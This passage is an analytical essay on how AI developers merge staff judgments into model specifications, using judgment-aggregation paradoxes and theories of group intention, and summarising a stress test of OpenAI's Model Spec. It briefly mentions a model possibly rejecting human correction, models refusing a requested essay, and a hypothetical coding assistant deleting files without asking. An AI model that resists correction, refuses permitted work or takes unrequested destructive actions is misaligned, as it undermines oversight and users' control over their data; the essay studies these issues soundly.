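- Claude might come to believe, after careful thought, that accepting human correction is wrong in a particular case.
- One of the absolute prohibitions might turn out to be wrong in some situation.
- The helpfulness that Anthropic's business needs might conflict with what a good and wise agent would do.
- It is unclear whether Claude has moral status, and what Claude and Anthropic owe each other.

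The list doesn't include how Anthropic should settle disagreements among its staff. Anthropic expects to revise the document but doesn't set out a procedure for amendments there. Mowshowitz raises this in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. He would like Anthropic to promise that it will always consult at least Askell and the latest version of Claude Opus about changes, and will say so publicly if it overrides either of them. Askell would have a right to be heard but not a veto, so someone else would still have to decide.

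The lead authors can't fill these gaps just by explaining what they meant. In a March 2026 talk at Yale Law School about writing documents of this kind, Joe Carlsmith said he was speaking for himself, not his employer. This disclaimer is common, but it matters if someone wants to treat an author's explanation as the company's view.

### Do published specifications contradict themselves?

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of a specification's consistency described here, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They looked for requests to which AI models respond very differently, reasoning that models have more room to diverge when their guidance is unclear or conflicting.

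The researchers began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". They drew 150,000 random pairs of values. For each pair, they had AI models write a user request that forced a choice between the two values, and two slanted versions of that request, one favoring each value. In one request, a user wants a paragraph, with no caveats, telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests.

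The researchers then collected answers from twelve models (five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI). Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favored each of the two values. More than 70,000 requests in a varied set of about 300,000 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

To test whether disagreement pointed to problems in a specification, the researchers used OpenAI's, which they called the only detailed one available to the public in October 2025. Anthropic published its current constitution three months later. The researchers' choice doesn't show how Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta combine their staff's views, or whether any of them has described a procedure since October 2025.

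Three AI models acted as judges. Each read the whole Model Spec and decided whether answers from the five OpenAI models complied with it. An answer failed if a majority of the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The researchers checked 1,000 requests of each type:

| Requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
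| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

When the researchers divided requests more finely by how much OpenAI's models disagreed, all five models failed on 0.7% of the low-disagreement requests and 9.7% of the high-disagreement ones. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of problems in the specification's text. They argue that if a specification is clear and five models give very different answers, at least one answer should usually be acceptable. This is a reasonable clue but not proof, since there could be an acceptable answer that none of the five gave.

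Reading individual cases, the researchers found what they call direct contradictions, mainly between the principle that a model should "assume best intentions" and the rules against giving dangerous help. A request may have a legitimate research use and also carry a risk that the Model Spec doesn't mention. Answering it may break the safety rules, but refusing fails to assume the best about the user. OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority so that the more important one takes precedence, but the ranking doesn't help when it is unclear whether the more important rule applies.

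Another example is less convincing. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues say that this conflicts with OpenAI's rules on presenting any point of view, and compare the essay to the Model Spec's example of a tobacco company's business plan, which the model should write without moralizing. But the model can write the plan without making false statements, which would be hard to do in the essay, so someone could consistently want it to write the plan and refuse the essay. And if the refusal does break OpenAI's rules, the problem may be how OpenAI trained the models, not the rules themselves.

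The figures also warrant some caution. The researchers designed the requests to force hard choices, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use. The judges were AI models. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since the study. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, or took part in its fellowship program.

### What the judges' disagreements add

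The three judges often disagreed about whether the same answer complied with the same text. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged problems in 48.1% of 5,000 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%. Any two judges agreed 68% to 77% of the time. If one objection had been enough to fail an answer, all five OpenAI models would have failed on 49.4% of the requests with high disagreement, instead of 9.7%.

In one case, a parent asked a model for a home-school science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 judged that the answer complied because everything in it was accurate. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the requirement to be factual. Zhang and colleagues checked disagreements like this and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the principles rather than carelessness.

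This is some evidence against relying heavily on an agreed text. The judges were given the same document but reached opposite verdicts on cases it didn't cover. They were AI models, and employees who had spent months discussing the rules might agree more often. Still, the researchers considered these questions of interpretation subjective for people too.

The study also combines judgments in a way that Kornhauser and Sager described. Each judge considers which principles an answer might violate and then gives a verdict, but the study takes a majority vote only on the verdicts. Two judges can therefore fail an answer for different reasons, much as the Justices in *Tidewater* upheld an Act without a majority for either argument. A record of votes on each principle would help OpenAI more than the verdict alone, because it would show which passage to rewrite.

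### Could combining views have caused the contradictions?

Combining staff's views could have produced a contradictory text, but the contradictions aren't evidence that it did. A single author can contradict herself, especially in a long document or when the text is applied to a request she never imagined. Anthropic expects its constitution to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory" in some cases, although one person wrote most of it. A text can also become inconsistent when someone updates one passage and forgets another.

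The form of a contradiction sometimes helps narrow down its cause. If two sentences contradict each other even without a third, majority votes by the same consistent people can't have produced them both. Perhaps somebody was confused, or different groups decided the two sentences.

The conflict over dangerous help needs three statements. For example:

1. The model should help if a request plausibly has a legitimate use.
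2. The model should refuse if a request could contribute to serious harm.
3. This request plausibly has a legitimate use and could contribute to serious harm.

Each of three employees could reject a different statement, as in a discursive dilemma. But a single author who wrote the first two statements without thinking of such a request would produce the same text.

A consistent text doesn't show that the staff's majority views were consistent, because the company may never have asked staff for their reasons, or an editor may have removed a conflict before publication.

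To document a discursive dilemma inside an AI developer, a researcher would need to know what each person involved thought about a set of connected questions, preferably before they settled on a common position. The accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic and the stress test contain no staff votes or individual judgments of this sort, so none of them documents such a dilemma. A specification's revision history wouldn't be enough, because it shows which words changed but not who wanted to change them.

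OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people outside it, from around the world, about how its models should behave and compared their views with the Model Spec. They largely agreed with it, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. It also published a dataset from the project. OpenAI could run a similar but much smaller survey of the people who approve the Model Spec. If each of them privately answered the connected questions before a meeting, the company could check whether the majority answers were consistent with each other.

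## Can the result be an intent that no employee holds?

Even if a survey of OpenAI's approvers found that their majority answers were consistent, it might also find that no approver agreed with every one of those answers. The claim that a company intends something none of its employees intends can mean two things. The *weak claim* is that no employee accepts the company's whole judgment set, though each may accept most of it. The *strong claim* is that the company accepts a particular conclusion that every employee rejects.

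If the strong claim is true, so is the weak one, because someone who rejects a conclusion can't accept a judgment set that contains it. But the weak claim is often true when the strong one is false.

### A policy that nobody chose

Suppose three employees vote on whether a model may swear when a user asks it to, recommend a particular brand, and write a student's essay:

| | Swear? | Recommend a brand? | Write the essay? |
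|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Employee 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Employee 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

The company allows all three, a combination no employee wanted. Its policy is consistent, since swearing has nothing to do with essays, so the weak claim can hold without any logical link between the rules. If the number of voters is odd, it requires at least three rules, because any two majorities share a member, and that person agrees with both results.

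Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) show in *The paradox of multiple elections* that the winning combination can be the least popular one. One of their examples, restated as yes-or-no questions, has eleven voters and four questions. Eight voters each say yes to three questions and no to one, with two of the eight opposing each question. The other three vote no on everything. Every question passes by six votes to five, although nobody votes yes on all four and the most popular combination is no on all four. Scarsini (1998) adds in *A strong paradox of multiple elections* that the combinations most similar to the winner can also receive no votes.

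Brams and colleagues found a real case in the ballots of about 1.8 million people in Los Angeles County in 1990. Voters approved 11 of 28 propositions and rejected 17, but no voter had chosen that combination. This is not very surprising, because there are about 268 million ways to vote yes or no on 28 propositions, so most combinations were bound to get no votes, and anyone who skipped even one proposition couldn't match the result. With only two questions, somebody must support both results, but that group may be small. In 1993 the U.S. House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, and only 18% of its members voted for both.

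The weak claim isn't necessarily bad news. Each of the three employees above got their way on two rules out of three, which many people would call a fair compromise. Majority voting can also produce a policy that most people mostly oppose, as with these five employees:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | yes | no | no |
| Employee B | no | yes | no |
| Employee C | no | no | yes |
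| Employees D and E | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

A, B and C each disagree with two of the three results. If the company held a vote between this policy and its exact opposite, the opposite would win three to two. This is Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

*Ostrogorski's paradox*, named after the political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski, is the equivalent in party politics. Suppose one party promises yes on all three rules and its rival promises no on all three. If everyone votes for the party they agree with on more rules, the rival wins, even though a majority disagrees with it on every rule. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) uses the name more broadly, for any case where the package of majority positions would lose to another package.

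Employees D and E agree with the whole policy, so the weak claim is false here. A policy can therefore be unpopular even if it matches somebody's views exactly, and it can suit everyone fairly well without matching anyone's views exactly.

Anscombe's paradox can't occur if the majorities on the separate questions average at least three-quarters, according to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023). At most a quarter of all the votes then go against the results. The paradox requires more than a quarter, because more than half the voters must each disagree with more than half the results.

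Pigozzi (2005) argues in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making* that Ostrogorski's paradox and the discursive dilemma have a similar structure, but only the discursive dilemma produces a logical inconsistency. In Ostrogorski's paradox, the winner depends on whether one counts votes by issue or by party.

### Twenty rules and 5,000 employees

The weak claim becomes more likely as a specification gets longer. If 60% of a staff back each of 20 rules, and their views on different rules are independent, the share who back all 20 is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. In a staff of 5,000, that is an average of 0.2 people, so there is probably nobody who agrees with the whole document. Larger majorities help:

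| Support for each rule | Share who back all 20 | Average number in a staff of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.004% | 0.2 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 4 |
| 80% | 1.2% | 58 |
| 90% | 12% | 608 |
| 95% | 36% | 1,792 |

But large majorities help less as the number of rules grows. With 100 independent rules, even 90% support for each would leave an average of about 0.1 people who backed them all.

Views about AI are surely not independent, and correlation can raise or lower the number of employees who back every rule. Suppose half the staff are permissive and have a 90% chance of backing any permissive rule, while the cautious half have a 30% chance. Each rule still gets 60% support overall. If all 20 rules are permissive, about 6% of the staff, or 300 people, back every one. If ten rules are permissive and ten are cautious, with the two groups' chances reversed for the cautious rules, the expected number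 falls to about 0.01 people, which is lower than if everyone's views were independent.

The Los Angeles ballots had a similar pattern. About 1.7% of voters said no to all 28 propositions, far more than chance would produce, but the winning combination was a mixture of yes and no. Brams and colleagues also found that 26% of voters said yes to all three related environmental propositions on the same ballot and 25% said no to all three, while fewer than 6% chose the mixture that won. A specification meant to balance helpfulness against caution may well be a mixture that few people on either side would have written.

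### A conclusion that everyone rejects

A policy that nobody chose is more worrying when the rules affect one another. Suppose three employees are voting on three rules, each of which would add a warning to the model's replies. Each employee wants a different pair of warnings, and all of them think having all three would be the worst outcome, because users would stop reading. If they vote on one warning at a time and each supports the two they want, each warning gets two of the three votes, so all three pass. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011) study paradoxes like this, in which voting issue by issue selects a combination that every voter ranks below another one.

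The strong claim has a similar structure. List and Pettit's three workers, who must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, vote like this:

| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Votes in favor | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

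If the workers vote on the three conditions and act on the results, they give up the pay rise against every worker's wishes. In the contract case, Judge 3 at least agreed that the defendant was liable, but among the workers the overlap of the three majorities "has no members at all", as List and Pettit put it.

With more premises, the majorities can be much larger. Suppose a conclusion requires ten premises to be true, and a staff of 5,000 is split into ten equal groups that each reject a different premise. Each premise then has the support of 4,500 people, or 90% of the staff, but nobody supports the conclusion.

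An AI company could face the same problem. Suppose three employees have to decide whether a coding assistant should delete unused files without asking when a user tells it to tidy up a project. They agree that it should if and only if all three of these conditions hold:

- Users who ask for a tidy-up expect the assistant to delete things.
- The assistant can reliably tell which files are unused.
- Users can easily recover a file deleted by mistake.

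A support manager rejects the first condition because customers have told her they expected a list of files to approve. An engineer rejects the second, having seen the assistant mistake a rarely used file for an unused one. A security specialist rejects the third because many users keep no backups. All three want the assistant to ask first. But each condition has a two-to-one majority, so if the company votes on the conditions and applies the rule, the assistant deletes files without asking. No employee intends this, though whether the company does is a separate question.

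The strong result should be fairly rare in a group this small. If three people are equally likely to accept or reject each of three premises, independently, there is an 8.2% chance that all the premises pass while most of the group rejects the conclusion, and a 1.2% chance that they all pass while everyone rejects it. In a large staff with independent views, someone will usually accept all three premises. The strong result becomes more plausible if each department objects to a different premise, or if a conclusion depends on many premises. If a conclusion depended on the 20 independent rules above, each with 60% support, probably no one in a staff of 5,000 would accept it.

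### Which procedures allow it?

Here is how the two claims fare under different procedures, assuming that each employee is consistent:

| Procedure | Can the company accept what everyone rejects? | Can the whole result be one that nobody holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on the premises | Yes, with three or more premises | Yes |
| A different specialist decides each premise | Yes, with two or more premises | Yes |
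| Questions in turn, standing by earlier votes | Yes, if the conclusion comes last | Yes |
| Closest consistent position | Yes, on some agendas | Yes |
| Best-supported judgments first | No | Yes |
| Veto rule | No | Yes |
| Majority vote on the conclusion only | No | No |
| Adopt one member's whole judgment set | No | No |

Specialists can produce the strong result with only two people. Suppose the pharmacist is responsible for judging whether dosage limits are easy to find, and the misuse researcher for judging whether the people who ask can be trusted. The pharmacist thinks the limits are easy to find, but privately thinks that most people who ask mean harm. The researcher trusts the people who ask, but doubts that reliable figures are easy to find. Each approves the premise they are responsible for, so the model answers even though both of them think it should refuse.

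When the conclusion needs every premise, requiring a larger majority for each premise can prevent the strong result. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) shows that the majority must be more than 1 − 1/*K* of the members, where *K* is the number of premises. That is more than two-thirds for the coding assistant's three premises, and more than 90% for a conclusion with ten.

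This remedy fails for some other kinds of rule. Suppose a model should answer if at least two of four considerations favor it. Everyone on the staff thinks the first consideration favors answering, and each third of the staff thinks a different one of the other three does too. Everyone therefore thinks the model should answer, but only the first consideration has majority support, so the model refuses.

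Lowering the thresholds doesn't solve the problem. To avoid overruling everyone in this example, at least one of the last three considerations must pass with the support of only a third of the staff. The same is true whichever consideration has unanimous support, so at least two of the four must pass with a third. If one third of the staff accept only the first of those two, another third accept only the second, and the rest accept none of the four, then nobody thinks the model should answer, but it does because two considerations pass. Nehring proves that when there are four or more premises and a conclusion needs more than one but not all of them, every non-dictatorial method of deciding the premises separately can overrule a unanimous staff.

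The rule that picks the closest consistent position handles the coding assistant sensibly. Accepting all three conditions and deletion without asking produces six disagreements with the employees, while adopting any one employee's position produces four. But the rule can go wrong when the guidance repeats premises. Suppose ten employees each reject a different one of ten premises, and the guidance states every premise twice, as a principle and as an equivalent example. Accepting everything then produces 30 disagreements, three per employee. Adopting one employee's position produces 36, four with each of the other nine. The rule therefore accepts the conclusion that all ten employees reject.

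*A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule that avoids this. It takes judgments in order of support and adopts each one unless it conflicts with those already adopted. Unanimous judgments come first, and they can't conflict with one another because every member holds them all. For the coding assistant, the company would first adopt "ask before deleting", then two of the three conditions. It would have to reject the remaining condition, and because all three have equal support, it would need a tie-breaker to choose which one.

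A rule that prevents the strong result can still produce the weak one. In the dosage case, for example, the veto rule rejects both premises, although none of the three reviewers rejects both.

### Wouldn't the staff notice?

People in a real company may well notice that they have reached a conclusion they all oppose, and change a premise. But they still have to choose which majority to overrule, and their unanimous opposition to the conclusion doesn't determine which one.

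The choice of which premise to reject affects other cases. If the staff decide that users can't easily recover deleted files, the assistant may delete without asking on a system that makes automatic backups. If they decide instead that the assistant can't reliably tell which files are unused, it must ask even there. With ten premises, the staff would have to tell 90% of their colleagues that the company had rejected something those colleagues believed. The staff could keep every premise by rejecting the rule that connects the premises to the conclusion, but everybody accepts that rule too.

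The staff also have to think of the conclusion. A specification might contain the three conditions and the general rule but no instructions for when a user asks for a tidy-up. Most reviewers would agree with each sentence, and they might discover the conclusion only when the assistant deleted someone's files.

It isn't obvious that the staff's preference should always prevail, either. Nehring thinks a unanimous preference should carry great weight when a decision mainly affects the people making it, as with the workers' own pay, but much less when they share responsibility for a decision about others, as judges do. Employees deciding how a model should treat its users seem closer to the judges.

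Staff who unanimously reject the conclusion are sometimes also likely to be wrong. Suppose the premises are factual and as likely to be true as false, and each employee independently has a 70% chance of being right about each one. If three employees support each of three premises by two to one, each premise is 70% likely to be true, but the chance that all three are true is about 34%, so the employees are probably right to reject the conclusion. If ten employees support each of ten premises by nine to one, the chance that all ten are true is about 99%, so the conclusion they reject is almost certainly correct.

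In that case, each employee has a good reason to reconsider after learning that nine colleagues disagree with them about a premise. But Nehring argues that if the employees already know one another's views and still reject the conclusion, the company has no extra information that would justify overruling them.

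## Is such a result an intention of the organization?

When the three employees vote on the conditions one at a time, the result is a coding assistant that deletes files without asking, though all three wish it wouldn't. Nobody at the company intended that. Whether the company intended it depends on what it takes for an organization to intend something. Some philosophers think an organization can have intentions distinct from those of its members. Others think there is nothing beyond individuals' attitudes and actions, but they disagree about which attitudes count.

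### Pettit's argument for group minds

The simplest view treats a group's attitudes as a summary of its members' attitudes. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that saying the working class is determined to resist a law means only that all or most workers are determined to resist it. On this view, the company doesn't intend the deletions, because none of its employees intends them.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, replies that a summary doesn't give us a group with an attitude. If shared opinion were enough, we might as well count every subset of workers who mostly agree as one more thinker. His own argument covers only groups that pursue a purpose, such as political parties, trade unions and business corporations:

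1. A group with a purpose has to make judgments about how to pursue it, and over time it builds up a record of them.
2. Sooner or later, the record settles how the group ought to judge a new question, and the members' votes may go the other way.
3. If the group lets the contradiction stand, its actions can't all serve its purpose, and both members and outsiders will stop taking it seriously.
4. The group therefore has to keep its judgments consistent, even when that means overruling its members.

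A group could always restore consistency by dropping an earlier commitment, but Pettit thinks nobody would rely on a group that did this every time. The group must often keep its earlier commitments and accept what follows from them.

AI developers fit this description fairly well. OpenAI tries to keep its Model Spec consistent, and Anthropic requires its narrower guidelines to agree with its constitution. Businesses that build on a model would have trouble planning if the developer's published principles never constrained its decisions.

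Pettit then argues that a group of this kind behaves like an agent. It holds views over time, revises them when the evidence changes, and acts on them to reach its goals. He rejects several reasons for saying that it only looks like an agent. One is that a mind has to be made of something mental, which he rejects because a brain isn't made of anything mental either. Pettit admits that group agents are limited, and calls them "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic". They have no perception or memory of their own, no degrees of belief, and no views on matters outside their purpose.

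We can also hold such a group to its commitments. A poll might find that the public wants lower taxes, more defense spending and more spending on everything else. We can't accuse the public of breaking a commitment, because its members never agreed to form a consistent view together. But a political party with that program would deserve the criticism, and so would a developer that published an inconsistent specification.

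Pettit extends this argument from judgments to intentions. By voting on three conditions, the workers give up a pay rise that each of them wants to keep. Once the votes are in, he says, the chairperson can announce that "our intention is fixed", and the group is disposed to act on it. At that moment, no worker intends to give up the money. Each will later intend to play a part, but Pettit regards these individual intentions as effects of the group's intention, so the group's intention can't consist of them. By the same reasoning, the company intends the deletions as soon as someone has counted the votes on the three conditions.

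### What a group's views depend on

None of this requires a group mind that is independent of the members. Pettit thinks that if two companies had staff with exactly the same judgments and the same willingness to follow a certain procedure, the companies would have the same judgments and intentions too. Philosophers call this kind of dependence *supervenience*.

In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit add that a group's judgment on a proposition depends on its members' whole judgment sets, and usually can't depend only on what they think of that proposition. This table compares the staff in the coding example with a second staff who all doubt that users expect anything to be deleted. Both companies vote on the conditions:

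| | Users expect deletion? | Assistant can tell which files are unused? | Files are easy to recover? | Delete without asking? | Company's judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First staff | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | delete |
| Second staff | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | ask first |

Everyone on both staffs opposes deletion, but the companies reach opposite judgments. Someone who knew only what the employees thought about deletion couldn't say what either company thought about it.

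List and Pettit conclude that talk of individuals can't easily replace talk of group agents. As the philosopher Moen restates their argument, if few or no members hold a judgment, we can't attribute it to them, so we must attribute it to the group itself.

Sylvan disputes this in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012). He thinks a group's belief may depend on its members having an attitude weaker than belief toward the same proposition. Employees who think the deletion rule is wrong can still go along with it as company policy, write code for it and defend it to customers. If the company's view consists of this, it requires no mind beyond theirs. Sylvan also argues that if List and Pettit mean that nobody can predict a group's views from facts about its members, the claim is either false or uncontroversial. The table partly supports his argument, because anyone who knew the procedure and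 each employee's answers to all the questions could work out what both companies would decide.

His first suggestion works less well when nobody has noticed the conclusion, because employees can't go along with a policy on deletion they have never considered. At most they are willing to accept whatever follows from the rules. List and Pettit could reply that the company's judgment then exists without any individual attitude toward deletion, and Sylvan that the company has no view yet.

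In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) argue that the conditions List and Pettit take from the theory of judgment aggregation can't naturally be read as descriptions of how groups form judgments. This objection matters for a developer that settles most questions by discussion and editing, because it may never have a procedure that turns every possible combination of staff judgments into a company judgment.

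### Joint commitments and shared plans

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert offers another explanation of how a group can have an intention that none of its members personally has. In her view, people intend something together when they are *jointly committed* to intending it as if they were one person. Suppose two friends agree to hike to the top of a hill, but on the way up each privately decides to stop halfway and doesn't mention it. Gilbert thinks they still have a plan to reach the top, because neither can cancel it alone and each would owe the other an explanation for turning back.

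The three employees could be jointly committed to the deletion rule in this sense even if they all dislike it. Gilbert's account also explains why Joe Carlsmith told his audience at Yale that he was speaking for himself. Someone who is jointly committed to a view with her colleagues has to signal when she is speaking only for herself, or they could fairly complain.

A joint commitment requires the people involved to have openly expressed their readiness for it, but most of a large staff will never have heard of the deletion rule. Gilbert answers that people can also jointly commit to accepting the decisions of some person or body. By joining the company, employees might accept that certain colleagues can decide on its behalf. Pettit would still not be satisfied, because people could equally commit to following the majority on every question, and the majority's answers could contradict one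 another. He doesn't think a group with contradictory views is an agent.

The philosopher Michael Bratman ties a shared intention much more closely to what individuals intend. Two people painting a house together share an intention to paint it if each intends that they paint it, each does so partly because the other does, and all of this is common knowledge between them. They can have different reasons. One may hate the color while the other is worried about mildew.

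Bratman's conditions make it hard for a group to share an intention that none of its members holds. If none of the three employees intends the assistant to delete files without asking, they don't share an intention that it should. They may share a more general intention to release an assistant that follows whatever rules their procedure produces. The deletions would then result from their shared intention without being part of it.

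These conditions are harder to apply to a developer with thousands of staff. *Bratman on institutional agency* notes that people in a large institution may not know what outcome they are contributing to and may have no contact with most of the others. Some philosophers therefore attribute plans directly to the institution. Bratman agrees that institutions can be agents but tries to construct their agency from individual and shared plans. If he succeeds, a company could intend something that no employee favors, provided it resulted from a procedure that enough employees planned to follow.

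In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how individuals synchronize their intentions. One difference is that Tomasello's account is based on experiments.

Kirk Ludwig goes further than Bratman and argues that only individuals are agents. He reads "The board approved the budget", which looks like a sentence about one agent, as a sentence about several people who each contributed to the approval in ways their positions allow. When a single employee signs a contract, we can say that the company signed it, because the people concerned accept a rule that gives her signature this effect.

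On Ludwig's view, "the company intends the assistant to delete files" is shorthand for facts about who voted for what, who can turn the votes into instructions, and who means to carry them out. List and Pettit would point out that none of these people thinks the files should be deleted, but Ludwig's view doesn't require anyone to think so. A programmer can intend to write the deletion code because it is her job, and her intention explains why the assistant deletes files. A drawback of this view is that if nobody at the company has considered a certain kind of request, there may be no individual intentions for a statement about the company's intention to summarize.

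### Can we do without group minds?

Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, thinks that the discursive dilemma doesn't by itself establish that groups have minds. Pettit would also have to show that we can't do without the idea of group minds, perhaps by showing that the best explanations of social events refer to them. Roth doubts that any theory in social science is well enough established for this, because there are usually rival explanations that mention only individuals. We don't need to suppose that a puppet has a mind if there is a puppeteer, and the same goes for a group that does whatever its charismatic leader wants. A developer whose chief executive settled every dispute could be such a group.

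Roth finds a better argument in the members' own position. People who want their party to win an election, or their company to make a reliable assistant, will see without needing a theory of society that they have to keep the group's decisions consistent with one another. But Pettit then has to explain how the people who carry out a group's intention relate to that intention, and Roth warns that some natural explanations would undermine the idea of a group mind.

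If the programmer intends the assistant to delete files, at least one person holds the company's intention, and hers might be enough to explain what happens. If she doesn't intend it, it is hard to see how she could write the deletion code on purpose. Pettit holds that a person always decides whether to act in her own name or the company's. The programmer could therefore intend the deletions as an employee, even though she thinks they are a bad idea.

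In *Why Change the Subject?*, Szigeti (2014) agrees with Pettit that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds, and that a group's views can be irrational even when each member's views are consistent. But he denies that groups reason. He thinks that when a company notices and removes a contradiction, individuals do the noticing and removing. They may do it for the company's sake, but a reason to keep the company consistent is still a reason for a person to act.

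Szigeti also asks where the procedure came from. If an administrator who had read about the theorems imposed it, one person's action made the group rational. If the group chose it by voting, that vote also needed a procedure, and so on without end. Pettit had anticipated this regress. He thinks people follow some procedures because that is how things are done, and endorse them by not objecting or leaving when they could. This stops the regress, but an individualist can say that the procedure then rests on what each person is willing to tolerate.

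One motive for believing in group intentions is that they give us somebody to blame when no individual seems responsible, for example when a rule that no employee wanted deletes a user's important file. Szigeti rejects this reason too, in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?* (2014). His example is a university committee that awards tenure to a Ms Borderline after voting separately on her research, teaching and service, although every member thinks she fails one requirement. A rival, Ms Secondbest, complains that nobody on the committee wanted this result. If the committee had voted directly on tenure, Ms Borderline could have complained that it found her good enough in all three areas. Szigeti argues that since someone has a complaint under either procedure, neither the members nor the committee did anything blameworthy. The loser may still deserve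 some redress, such as a second chance a year later.

He reports that Ludwig would not go even that far. The result also depended on the committee having three members instead of four, and nobody thinks this gives the loser grounds for complaint.

The coding company has less of an excuse than the committee. The committee had to disappoint one of the two candidates, but the company could have tested what its rules implied before it released the assistant. Szigeti allows that people are sometimes responsible for failing to think about how their views will combine with those of others. It would be reasonable to blame a manager who never checked, and one could do so without deciding whether the company has a mind.

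### How would we find out what a group intends?

We usually find out what people intend by asking them, and we don't need to know how they came to intend it. Flanagan (2018) argues that groups are different, because a group can't report its own attitudes in the first person. We can identify its intention only by looking at whatever determined it. This is true even when a company has a spokesperson, because her statement counts as the company's only if someone authorized it. To check that, we have to look at particular people and the procedure they followed.

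*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* sets out a way to test whether the U.S. Supreme Court has a mind of its own. In some cases, like *Tidewater*, only a minority of the Justices accept the reason stated for the Court's decision. If later courts give such a reason as much weight as reasons that a majority accepted, this would suggest that the Court holds views apart from those of its members. If they give more weight to reasons with majority support, the Court's views look more like those of most Justices.

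A similar test could work for a developer. Suppose its specification gives a reason that most of the staff reject. When the staff write guidance for new cases, they might follow the stated reason or the one most of them accept. If they regularly followed the stated reason, Pettit would have some evidence that the company has a view of its own. An individualist could still say that the staff were just doing their jobs.

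### Is a judgment about what to do an intention?

The impossibility theorems concern propositions that a group accepts, such as "the assistant should ask first". A group can accept such a proposition without intending to act on it. Many people judge that they should exercise more but never plan to. Likewise, a company can publish a rule without ever asking anyone to train the model to follow it.

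Pettit closes this gap by assuming that the group is firmly disposed to act on its votes. That is plausible for three workers deciding about their own pay. At an AI company, a sentence in a specification leads to action only if other people collect examples, train the model on them and test the result. Until someone starts that work, it is safer to say that the company has made a judgment than that it has formed an intention.

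Intentions also don't fit the theorems' usual assumption of deductive closure, because people don't intend everything that follows from what they intend. A manager who intends to cancel every over-budget project doesn't intend to cancel one that she wrongly believes is under budget. Similarly, a company can intend to apply its general rule about files without intending the deletions it requires, if nobody there has worked out that it requires them.

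Intentions also don't have to be complete. Someone who doesn't intend to visit Paris needn't intend to stay away. This gives a group more freedom than the theorems allow. It could decide on each possible plan separately, adopt only those that very large majorities support, and leave the rest open. With the thresholds described earlier, at least one employee would agree with all the adopted plans, so the company would have no intention that every employee rejects.

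The trouble comes back when a group has to find the means to its ends. Bratman argues that intending something commits a person to working out how to do it. Anyone who intends an end, and believes that there is only one way to achieve it, has to adopt that means or give something up. Suppose that three other employees have the following views about tidying up files:

| | Aim to tidy up without interrupting the user? | Is deleting without asking the only way? | Plan to delete without asking? |
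|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Employee 2 | yes | no | no |
| Employee 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Employee 2 would move unused files to a folder that the user can check later. Employee 3 thinks a short interruption does no harm. Each has a sensible combination of aims, beliefs and plans, but the majority has an aim and rejects what it believes is the only way to achieve it. That would be irrational in a single person.

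The first and last columns are about intentions, and the middle one is about a belief, so the discursive dilemma isn't confined to judgments. If the reasoning had another step, all the employees could oppose the plan, just as all the workers opposed giving up the pay rise.

### Do other attitudes combine more easily?

*The Aggregation of Propositional Attitudes* (Dietrich and List, 2010) extends the theory of judgment aggregation to probabilities and preferences. One of its theorems covers both the dictatorships that arise for yes-or-no judgments and the averaging of people's probabilities. Averaging avoids inconsistency because the average of coherent sets of probabilities is always coherent.

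The three dosage reviewers, for example, might give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers:

| | *P*: easy to find | *Q*: mostly legitimate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Reviewer 2 | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Reviewer 3 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Average | 63% | 63% | 33% |

The bottom row is consistent, because two claims can each be more likely than not even though they are probably not both true. If the company wants the model to answer only when it is likely that both claims are true, the model refuses. Every reviewer has an equal say, so this consistency doesn't require a dictator.

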